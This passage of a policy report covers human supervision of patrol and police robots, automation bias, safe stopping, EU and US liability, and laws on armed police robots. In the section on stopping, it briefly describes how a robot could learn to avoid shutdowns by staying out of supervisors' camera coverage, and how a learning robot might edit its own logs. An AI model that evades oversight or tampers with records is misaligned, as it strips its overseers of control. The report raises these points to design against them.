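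Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, presents an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

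This matters for any safety case that counts the supervisor as a second safeguard. Suppose 1 per cent of the robot's requests are mistaken. If supervisors catch 80 per cent of those, as the maker assumes, two bad actions get through in every 1,000 requests. If they catch only 20 per cent, roughly as the inexperienced readers did, eight get through.

The size of the effect varies a lot, though. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Committing to an answer first may have protected them, although the tasks also differed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped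 greatly and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level without AI.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that did not find it used experts doing work like their own. Trained supervisors may therefore be less prone to the bias, but Dratsch's radiologists were also experts, and they showed it when reading mammograms.

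In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation distinguished enemy combatants from civilians, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants usually reversed their choices when it did. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. Making a virtual robot more humanlike raised trust modestly, which is a reason not to give control-room systems faces or friendly voices.

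### What reduces the bias

Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, but we can learn little about the size of the effect because the estimates are so imprecise. For the patrol robot, a five-second clip of the person between the wagons is probably better than a paragraph of reasons, because the supervisor can check it at once.

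The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected errors less often when a correction took extra work. If rejecting a suggestion opens a form and approving it takes a single click, the interface itself leads people to approve.

The best-supported change is to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs without this step. The patrol supervisor would first see the scene and choose between following, waiting and calling a guard, then learn what the robot proposed. If that stretches each decision to two minutes, four robots would take up 40 minutes of the supervisor's hour, and one person could handle only three. Owners will be tempted to switch the feature off, so a rule should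 require it for decisions about people.

There is less evidence about training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not test the idea. Staged mistakes are still useful because they measure whether supervisors notice errors. An approval rate of 99 per cent can't show this, since the supervisor may be inattentive or the robot may be right 99 per cent of the time.

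Robots' requests may take up no more than 60 per cent of a supervisor's time, based on how long supervisors took in trials. If nobody answers within two minutes, the robot must take the safe waiting action named in its approval. Refusing a request must take no more steps than approving it, and the owner must not penalise refusals. Each month, every supervisor must receive at least 20 staged requests that they should refuse. If they approve one, software must block the action. The owner must report the results to the auditor.

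The figures of 60 per cent and 20 requests are illustrative. Twenty requests are too few to judge one supervisor, because someone who refuses 12 of them could have a true catch rate between about 36 and 81 per cent. The auditor should therefore pool results from several months or from the whole team.

### When stopping causes harm

Cutting the power can make a legged robot collapse on somebody, and it is worse for a drone. One that loses power at a height of 20 metres hits the ground at about 70 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Holding still can be dangerous too:

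| Situation | A stop that could injure someone | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot standing over a fallen worker | Cut the power, so that it collapses | Step away, then lie down |
| Robot's foot on somebody's hand | Hold the position | Lift the foot, then hold |
| Robot crossing a live track | Freeze in front of a train | Clear the rails, then stop |
| Drone above a crowd | Cut the motors | Fly to a clear landing spot |

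The Machinery Regulation allows for this. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements. A lost connection must not create a hazard either, so the robot needs a safe response when no stop signal can reach it. (Many drones come under aviation law instead.)

A supervisor who has one second to react can't choose among four manoeuvres. It seems better to give them one button that triggers a safe stop planned in advance, and a separate guarded control that cuts the power when the robot's own movement is the danger. Testers should try both controls in every situation listed in the approval, including with a dummy under the robot.

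Training can also teach a robot to avoid being stopped. If the reward deducts points for an unfinished round and a stop ends the round, the robot can score higher by making stops rarer, such as by staying where the supervisor's cameras have poor coverage. To avoid this, engineers can leave interrupted rounds out of the score. The stop should run on hardware and software that the robot's learned policy can't change.

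### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight, given in consolidated form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Makers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state".

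Article 14 includes most of the conditions for useful supervision in some form, but it doesn't explicitly require enough time. It requires only that the measures suit the risks, the autonomy and the context, so an owner could try to argue that a supervisor handling 60 requests an hour meets it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since nothing in the experiments suggests that awareness alone cures it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight remains hard to define or test for. Workload limits and staged requests would give an inspector two things to measure.

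Article 14, like Article 15, should apply to robots through the Machinery Regulation. But the Commission's list of articles to carry over, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, omits Article 26, which requires the organisation using a system to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Makers will therefore have to build robots that people can supervise, but the owner's duty to provide supervisors will depend on other law, such as workplace safety rules. Member states can close this gap because the Machinery Regulation lets them set requirements to protect people while machines are in use.

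Article 14 will apply directly to remote face recognition. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for the police. The second check adds less than it seems to if both people see the machine's answer first, because the same bias affects both.

### One injury under EU law

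At 2 a.m. a patrol robot knocks over a track worker kneeling beside a rail and breaks the worker's wrist. A contractor trained the robot's current policy on demonstrations that included no kneeling people. The maker shipped that policy as an update, and the supervisor approved the route after looking at it for ten seconds.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date, so many guides still give it as "after 9 December". The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. The revised directive lets a worker claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that anyone was careless.

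Liability falls mainly on the maker. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates has control. The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence.

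The contractor is also liable if it supplied a defective component, which can be software. A trained policy clearly counts as a component, but it is less clear whether a batch of labelled recordings does, because nobody installs the recordings in the robot. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) warns that liability might extend to data annotators and algorithm trainers. A contractor that followed the maker's instructions exactly can defend itself by proving that those instructions caused the defect.

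The rail company would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control and then put it into service. The Directive uses product safety law's test for "substantial" where that law sets one, and the Machinery Regulation's test is narrow. A company that retrained the robot to pass people at half a metre might therefore escape this liability too. The worker could still sue the company for negligence or under employers' liability rules, which the Directive leaves to national law.

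Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification restarts this period. DataGuidance explains that such modifications include those made through an update or an AI system's continued learning.

The supervisor is not liable under the Directive, though national law may hold them or their employer responsible for carelessness. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system end up taking the blame for it. The Directive at least prevents a maker from paying the worker less because a third party also made a mistake, such as the supervisor's click. The worker's own fault, such as ignoring a closed-area sign, can still reduce the payment.

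Vecellio Segate and Daly asked in 2023 how to divide such liability among programmers, owners, operators and supervisors. Under the Directive, this division mostly doesn't reduce what the worker receives, because any liable company can be required to pay the full amount. The companies then divide the cost among themselves.

Workers also used to have difficulty proving their claims, because they cannot read a neural network. Now, once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, its causal role, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The defendant may rebut each of these presumptions.

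Purpose-built police robots fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but the Product Liability Directive contains no such exclusion.

### The same injury in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The worker would probably allege a design defect and, in many states, would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Training the robot on demonstrations that include kneeling people might be that alternative. Courts usually judge a product as it was when sold, which is poorly suited to a robot that keeps learning in use, although each update may count as a new supply. Plaintiffs have no general presumption of defect like the EU's, but they have broad rights to demand documents before trial. In many states the jury divides the blame and each defendant pays only its share, so the supervisor's hasty approval could reduce what the maker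 pays.

Most injured American employees receive workers' compensation and can't sue their employer. Railroad workers are an exception, because a 1908 federal law lets them sue for negligence.

If a police officer uses the robot, qualified immunity may also block a lawsuit. People can sue officers for violating their constitutional rights, but under *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982) officers are immune unless they violated clearly established law. To decide whether the law was clearly established, courts usually look for earlier cases with similar facts, and hardly any involve robots. Courts may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unlawful, so the next victim may have no precedent to cite either.

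In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police "seize" a person only by means they apply intentionally. If a patrol robot knocks down a bystander because of bad training, the police may therefore not have seized anyone in the constitutional sense, and the question of immunity may not arise. Cities don't have qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. The robot's maker can't invoke the officer's immunity, so a product claim may be the victim's best chance. Some states, including Colorado and New Mexico, allow claims under state law without qualified immunity as a defence.

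### Logs and incident reports

All of these claims depend on records, and the people who hold the records may have reasons to get rid of them. The owner may want to hide that a supervisor was overloaded, and the maker may want to hide a bad update. A robot that learns in service also shouldn't be able to edit its logs, especially if engineers use them to calculate its reward.

A separate recorder should store what the robot sensed, which policy version ran, what the supervisor saw, and every request, answer and stop. It can add a digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that if an entry is later deleted, the fingerprints no longer match. A copy should go promptly to a custodian independent of the robot's maker and owner. Footage of workers is sensitive, so the custodian should release it only for an investigation, a legal claim or a documented safety check.

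The Machinery Regulation's one-year storage period for safety-related decision data is shorter than the time limit for claims. An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so the data may lawfully be deleted before they sue. A defendant might also resist disclosure in court by pointing out that the Regulation reserves the data for the authorities.

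The custodian must keep routine logs for one year. If an injury, an emergency stop or a complaint occurs, it must keep for ten years the logs from one hour before the event to one hour after, and must give them to an injured person if a court orders it. Neither the maker nor the owner may delete or change them.

Regulators should learn of an incident much sooner from a report than from a lawsuit. Article 73 of the AI Act, which the Commission must also reflect in the machinery rules, gives makers at most 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 if somebody dies. American employers must generally report a worker's death within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24, but that duty doesn't cover an injured trespasser.

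Neither system collects near misses, which are far more common than injuries and would reveal a bad update before it hurts someone. Owners should report them monthly, along with the robots' hours and encounters, because ten near misses in 100 encounters require a different response from ten in 100,000. After a serious injury, 15 days is too long to wait to report when a whole fleet shares one policy. The maker should tell the regulator and every owner within a day, and restrict the skill involved on all the robots until it knows the cause. Police forces should also tell the public how they use robots.

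## Deciding whether a police robot may use force

Nobody wanted the patrol robot to break a track worker's wrist, but a police force might want a robot that can hurt people on purpose, to stop a gunman or drive somebody out of a room. Whether it should have one depends mainly on the law on police use of force, and better training and testing can't settle that question.

### Necessity, proportionality and imminent threat

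The main international text is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, which a United Nations congress adopted in 1990. It isn't a treaty, but human rights courts often rely on it. It says force must be necessary, so officers must try non-violent means first unless those have no chance of working. Force must also be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to what the officers are trying to achieve.

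Officers may fire at a person only to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few closely related situations, and only if less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They should give a warning when they safely can, and get medical help to anyone they injure as soon as possible.

American constitutional law is less demanding. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old fleeing a burglary, while reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others. They must give a warning where feasible.

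*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers all force used during an arrest or stop. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Graham had a broken foot when the police released him. The Court ruled that force must be objectively reasonable, given the seriousness of the crime, any immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing. Judges must judge the force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for "split-second judgments".

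Federal courts generally don't require police to choose the least harmful option that would work. Some states have stricter rules. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when it is necessary to defend human life, and has forbidden it against people who endanger only themselves.

### When no officer is in danger

If a man points a gun at an officer five metres away, the officer may shoot under any of these rules. If he points it at a robot whose operator is behind a wall 100 metres away, he threatens only the city's machine, so force needs a different justification, such as a threat to a neighbour or a hostage.

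If something forces officers to go in, such as a fire or a wounded person inside, police can reasonably argue that the robot only postpones the danger. Otherwise officers can keep waiting, and a robot that makes waiting safe is itself one of the less extreme means under the Basic Principles.

The allowance for split-second judgments should count for less when a robot's operator is safe, because the operator can usually take a second look. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the whole encounter and not only the moment of the threat, which makes it easier to ask why a commander didn't wait. But a court could still treat the operator as the "officer on the scene" and excuse a mistake because the camera picture was poor. A statute should rule out that excuse, since the police chose the camera.

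Medical help is harder to provide when a robot uses force in place of an officer. Someone hit by a stun weapon can lose control of their muscles and fall down the stairs, and a robot can't treat a head injury. If the police keep people close enough to help, those helpers may be in danger again, which removes part of the robot's advantage.

### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers at a protest march in Dallas. He killed five people and injured nine others, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022). Police cornered him in a college building. The gun battle lasted 45 minutes and negotiations another two hours, according to the trade magazine Government Fleet. The police chief said afterwards that Johnson had talked of killing more officers and claimed to have planted bombs.

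The police attached about a pound of explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him. No American police force had killed anyone with a robot before. Governing reports that a grand jury later found the killing justified.

Killing Johnson easily satisfies *Garner*, since he had just killed five people, but it is harder to justify under the Basic Principles. The chief explained that any other option would have exposed officers to grave danger. That is a good reason for not storming the building, but it doesn't show that the police had to stop waiting. The best reason to stop waiting is the claim about bombs, because if Johnson could have set them off from where he was, each further minute put bystanders at risk. Police found no such bombs, but they could not have known during the standoff that there were none.

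No part of the robot was trained, and an officer steered it throughout, so a law on learning robots or autonomous weapons would not have applied to the only well-known American case. The method also depended on Johnson being alone, because a bomb kills anyone near it.

### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco considered whether police robots may use force because a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and get approval to use it. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft police rules: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police struck it out, according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022).

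Police wanted to be able to attach explosives to robots to breach a barricade or disorient a suspect, but said they didn't want robots with guns, Fortune (2022) reported. A police statement quoted by Police Magazine (2022) called such a charge an "intermediate force option" but said it could be lethal.

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots* (2022) quotes wording that allowed robots to kill when lives were at risk and officers could not subdue the threat after trying other kinds of force or de-escalation. According to The Robot Report, officers could also meet the condition by deciding that the alternatives wouldn't work, without trying them. Only the chief, an assistant chief or a deputy chief could authorise lethal use, but this restriction didn't make the condition any harder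 to meet.

The policy needed a second vote a week later. By then the public had reacted angrily, and a coalition led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had campaigned against it. The supervisors unanimously banned lethal use for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee. Police across the bay in Oakland had hoped to mount a shotgun on a robot, but according to EFF, opposition was so strong that the proposal lasted only a few days.

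San Francisco's reversal concerned only deadly force, so it does not stop a robot from using pepper spray or a stun weapon. And if police may still use an explosive "to disorient", whether they have broken the rule may depend on what they say they intended.

### What a ban has to cover

EFF has been the most persistent critic of armed police robots. Its newest guidance for lawmakers, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), published on 30 November, lists requirements for such a bill. In June, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) argued that a law should cover both drones and robots, prohibit them from causing any bodily harm, including by less-lethal means, and stop cities and states from buying weaponised ones. In 2021 EFF had also insisted that it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system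 controls the machine. Existing bills take different positions on each of these points.

A ban on force by police robots could cover only lethal force or all bodily harm. A ban on lethal force alone would still allow less-lethal force, which is intended to stop a person without killing them, and most of the demand seems to be for this kind of force. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari) describes a drone accessory sold as a "sound distraction system", which fires a salvo of five bangs at 165 decibels. A handgun shot is about 140 decibels, so each bang has roughly 300 times the sound intensity. The maker could argue that the device isn't a weapon because it is meant to distract, but it could still damage someone's hearing. A rule should therefore take into account what a robot does to people as well as what it was designed for.

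The bills set different thresholds for harm. A New York City bill of 2021, which Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model, banned armed robots and any other use substantially likely to cause death or serious injury. Its 2026 successor, Introduction 871, lowers the threshold for other uses to "physical injury", according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026). New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) sets an even lower threshold, covering any use that "can potentially cause injury". Read literally, this could ban any heavy robot that uses the same corridors as people.

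The difference matters when a robot hurts somebody without a weapon. In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, police used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he fled, the operators drove the robot onto him and pinned him down. A ban on robots "equipped with a weapon" would cover the tear gas, if tear gas counts as a weapon, but not the pinning.

Introduction 871 will not apply to drones, its sponsor, Jennifer Gutiérrez, told CBS News in *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. This is a serious omission, because drones can reach a suspect faster than ground robots and companies have already proposed arming them. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, announced a Taser drone in 2022, then paused the project after most of its ethics board resigned. S3049 covers drones because it defines a robot as anything artificial that senses,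 processes and acts, whether a computer or a distant person operates it.

**Autonomous only or remote control too.** The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘Robots with guns’* (2026) reports that Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act of October 2026 aims to stop the city's police from acquiring autonomous weapons systems. Its sponsor promised that Atlanta would have no robots with guns, and *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) also describes a prohibition on armed robots. But on the usual definition, an armed robot that an officer steers isn't an autonomous weapon. Neither is one that picks a target by itself and waits for an officer's approval, so a maker could add an approval button and sell the machine to Atlanta.

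A ban on buying weaponised robots would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because the police bought an ordinary bomb-disposal robot and armed it themselves. A ban on use alone lets a police department keep armed robots in storage until a later council lifts the ban. Under S3049, no police agency shall "authorize" the prohibited uses, so it is unclear what happens when an officer improvises without authorisation. A better rule would bind officers as well as agencies.

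Massachusetts bill H.5444 would ban weaponised robots and the use of robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. According to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, police could still use robots in defined circumstances such as bomb disposal and emergencies with imminent threats. If the emergency exception covers armed robots, police could use them in nearly every standoff with a gunman.

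California's AB 2681 would have made it a minor offence to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot equipped with a weapon, with no exception for the police. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His reason, quoted in Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024), was that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots with less-lethal force, such as tear gas, to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open.

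A police review commission in Sacramento proposed the simplest rule, that neither robots nor drones be "a Use of Force option against any person", with no exceptions. The City of Sacramento published the recommendation.

The table applies these texts to four uses. In each, an officer steers the machine.

| Text | Bomb, as in Dallas | Tear gas from a ground robot | Pinning a suspect under an unarmed robot | Stun weapon on a drone |
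|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's 2022 reversal | Banned | Allowed | Allowed unless deadly | Allowed |
| New York City Introduction 871 | Banned | Probably banned | Banned if injury is substantially likely | Not covered |
| New York State S3049 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Perhaps allowed in an emergency | Perhaps allowed in an emergency | Perhaps allowed in an emergency | Perhaps allowed in an emergency |
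| California AB 2681 (vetoed) | Banned | Apparently banned | Not covered | Banned |
| Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sacramento proposal | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

S3049 looks like the strictest bill, but it also forbids police to use robots for surveillance, which it defines as any observation of civilians. An officer could not send a robot with a camera and a telephone to a barricaded man. That use spares lives on both sides, so a force rule shouldn't prohibit it by accident. (Patrols and routine watching need rules of their own.)

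New York senators introduced versions of S3049 in three successive sessions from 2021, and the latest went to the Senate's Codes Committee. New York City's Introduction 871 went to the council's Committee on Public Safety in April 2026. The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1, and in June 2026 the bill was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, with formal sessions due to end on 31 July. Massachusetts can still pass bills in informal sessions after that date, but a single member's objection can delay them.

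New York City's police already have a rule against arming robots, as Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told CBS News. A statute would still add protection, because a police force can rewrite its own rules.

### The argument for arming them

The case for armed police robots runs roughly like this:

1. A robot can approach a dangerous person without risking an officer's life.
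2. Officers who are not at risk can wait, so they shoot fewer people.
3. Sometimes they can't wait, because the person is about to kill somebody else.
4. In some of those cases an armed robot can stop the person when officers can't, or can do so at a lower cost in lives.
5. So police should have armed robots.

The first premise is clearly true. The second is plausible, and some cases fit it. In Los Angeles County in 2016, for example, a robot with a claw took a gun from an armed suspect. But in Dallas, the police had a robot and decided to stop waiting. A few cases also can't show how often robots reduce shootings.

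These two premises support sending in a robot but not arming it, because its claw, camera and loudspeaker work without a weapon. The argument for weapons depends on the third and fourth premises, and the fourth is the weak one. Someone about to kill a hostage may do it before the robot arrives. An explosive would probably kill the hostage too, and if the robot had a clear line of fire, a police marksman might have one as well. There are still cases in which only the robot can get there in time and it can use force without hurting anyone except the attacker, but they must be rare. Dallas, the best-known candidate, is one of them only if Johnson's bombs were a real and urgent threat.

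Newsom's argument is different because it applies to driving a suspect out with tear gas, which can be justified even when no one is about to die. Using gas may well be safer than sending officers through the door. But it should be compared with continuing to wait, since officers who can watch the room through a robot may not need to use gas or go in.

### The argument against

The opponents' case also has several steps:

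1. People use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them.
2. Cameras hide things, so operators make more mistakes and notice fewer of them.
3. Police come to use equipment bought for extreme cases in ordinary ones.
4. The resulting harm is greater than the harm that armed robots prevent.
5. So police should not have armed robots.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, calls the first effect "dehumanization" and says that police "may" be more prone to use force through a robot. The caution is right, because there is hardly any direct evidence from policing. Some military drone operators develop post-traumatic stress, so a screen doesn't numb everyone. Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated killing decisions, but they didn't compare a target on a screen with one met face to face, so their experiment doesn't settle the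 matter. Fear also makes officers shoot, and using a robot reduces that fear. The two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

The second premise is stronger. In an invented example, an operator handles 1,000 calls in which a person is holding something, and in 50 of them it is a gun. If the operator recognises 90 per cent of the guns but mistakes 5 per cent of the other objects for guns, they will correctly identify 45 guns and mistake about 48 other objects for guns. More than half the people who look armed on the screen are therefore holding something harmless, such as a phone or wallet. The same problem arises whenever guns are uncommon, including for an officer in the room. The robot helps if the operator uses the extra time to look again. It makes things worse if the picture is poor and the weapon makes it easy to act at once.

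A trained network that outlines "guns" on the video would have the same problem, and would also introduce automation bias in the operator who relies on it. The NYPD's (2026) policy for tactical robots is a partial safeguard. It requires operators to stay at the scene, control the robot manually and check the surroundings, which keeps them closer to events than they would be in a control room across the city.

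The evidence on the third premise is mixed. EFF cites military-grade Predator drones that flew over protests. 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) reports that San Francisco's police used robots for search warrants, though using unarmed robots more often is weak evidence of what police would do with armed ones. But the criminologist Michael White told Har and Lauer that companies had made special explosive charges for ending barricades and police departments hadn't wanted them.

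The fourth premise depends on how many uses of robot force would replace gunfire and how many would be additional. Suppose less-lethal robots save two lives a year in a state by replacing police gunfire, and one in 500 uses of these robots kills somebody. The robots would then reduce total deaths as long as they were used fewer than 1,000 times a year. At 500 uses, they would save one life on balance. But if 400 of those uses were against people whom officers would otherwise have talked to, the robots would also hurt 400 people unnecessarily. A police force that reports only how many shootings it avoided would leave out these injuries.

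Robots can also misfire or be hacked. Good engineering reduces both risks, but a hacked armed robot can do far more damage than a hacked camera. The Policing Project argues that the lack of regulation also hurts supporters of armed robots, because harm from unregulated use could cause a public backlash, possibly even against search-and-rescue robots.

### A barricaded gunman

A man has fired at officers from his house. Nobody else is inside, the neighbours have left and the police have surrounded the building. An unarmed robot can bring him a telephone, show the police where he is and stay there all night, which gives them nearly all the benefits claimed for an armed one. He is still dangerous, but only to somebody who goes in or crosses his line of fire. Lethal force would therefore be hard to justify under the Basic Principles, and tear gas is at least doubtful while the police can still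 talk to him.

If the gunman also has a hostage and says he will shoot the hostage in ten minutes, necessity and an imminent threat are easy to show. The objection that screens make force too easy is also much weaker, because officers would be entitled to shoot in person. The remaining question is whether the robot can hit the gunman without hitting the hostage. A robot with an explosive charge almost certainly couldn't, though one with an accurate gun perhaps could. But the police would have to own that armed robot, train with it and keep it ready for a situation that may never arise, and its use could spread in the meantime.

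A legislature that wants to allow for this case should write a much narrower exception than "imminent threats":

The chief of police may authorise force by a robot only if a person other than the suspect will probably die within minutes, officers cannot prevent this in any other way, and the operator can see the suspect and everyone the weapon could hurt. An officer must steer the robot and decide on each use of force. The police force must publish a full report within 30 days.

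Dallas would probably fail this test, unless the police had evidence beyond Johnson's word that he could set off bombs. That seems a weak reason to loosen the exception, because police in the United States had killed only one person with a robot by the end of 2022, which suggests that they very rarely need this power. A ban without any exception, like Sacramento's, would have done little harm, and it seems the better default for a city that has no armed robots yet.

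### A person in a mental health crisis

A woman alone in her flat is holding a kitchen knife and says she will kill herself. She has committed no serious crime and threatened nobody else. Many such calls end in a shooting because the knife endangers an officer in the doorway, but it can't hurt someone steering a robot from the car park. Sending the robot instead of an officer therefore removes most of what could justify force under *Graham*. California's ban on deadly force against people who endanger only themselves would also apply.

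The case for sending an unarmed robot looks strongest here, because it creates time and distance without leaving her alone. But a robot rolling into the room might terrify someone who is paranoid or hallucinating. A clinician or relative speaking through the door may do better, and the police should ask one for help before they send the robot.

Arming the robot does the most harm here. A stun weapon or pepper spray seems like a mild way to get the knife away from her, so an operator will be tempted to use it early. Her confusion can also easily look like defiance on a screen. Driving her into the open, as Newsom described for armed suspects, would bring a frightened woman with a knife towards armed officers and create the threat that would then justify shooting her.

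The hardest version is the moment when she starts to cut herself. Force could now save her life, and a flat ban on bodily harm would forbid the robot to use it. But someone has to stop the bleeding, so officers or medics need to be near the door anyway, and they can intervene with shields and gloves. The rule for these calls can therefore be strict about force and generous about everything else:

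> No officer or agency may use a robot or drone, armed or unarmed, to injure, restrain or threaten a person in a mental health crisis. They may use an unarmed one to see, talk and deliver things, and to remove a weapon if it can do so without touching the person. People able to give medical help must be close enough to reach the person within one minute.

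## Limiting police robots that patrol, watch and learn from police records

Most police robots carry no weapon, but they can still harm people by reporting the wrong person, recording where everybody goes, or repeatedly sending officers to the same streets.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

On 1 May 2026 the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 robots to work at busy junctions. Each is 1.88 metres tall, with a police cap and four wheels. According to the Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the robots make hand signals in time with the traffic lights, give pedestrians directions, and look for riders without helmets or stopped over the line. A robot asks the rider to correct the mistake. If three reminders don't work, the system sends the evidence to a police centre.

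Popa (2026) explains in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that an officer decides what action to take. The robots can't fine or detain anyone, because Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

This division limits the harm from errors. SUPCON, which makes the robots, told Reuters that they had given more than 170,000 warnings and recognised violations with over 95 per cent accuracy, according to The Standard's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*. If 5 per cent of the warnings were wrong, that would be 8,500 mistakes. A mistaken reminder annoys a rider for a moment, without the expense of a fine or the time needed to contest one. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can also affect the sensors, so a day of bad weather could cause many mistakes at once.

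When a police robot flags a rider for not wearing a helmet, an officer should look at the video before issuing a fine, and the rider should be able to see it too. Speed cameras already lead to fines with little human involvement, but they compare one measurement with a fixed limit, and inspectors can calibrate them. There is no such simple check for a trained network that has to distinguish a helmet from a hood.

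That review takes staff. Suppose 15 robots give 3,000 warnings a day and 5 per cent of these end in a file. At two minutes each, the 150 files take one officer five hours. At the same rate, 200 robots would produce 2,000 files a day, which would take more than eight officers a full shift each. If a city adds robots without adding reviewers, its officers will be as overloaded as the supervisor of twelve patrol robots.

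### Dividing powers task by task

A robot can usually be given a power if people can ignore its mistakes without legal or physical consequences. The table applies this test to five tasks.

| Task | The robot may | An officer must |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Reach the scene, send live pictures, carry a voice call | Decide whom to send, whether to enter a home and when to close the call |
| Patrol | Follow an approved route; report fires, injured people and open doors | Choose the districts, judge whether somebody is suspicious, question people |
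| Crowd control | Measure crowding, point out exits, repeat an officer's announcements | Order people to leave, close a street, decide whether to arrest |
| Traffic | Repeat the traffic lights' signals, remind people of the rules | Overrule the lights, issue fines |
| Stops | Carry the officer's voice, record the encounter | Decide to stop, search, test or arrest somebody |

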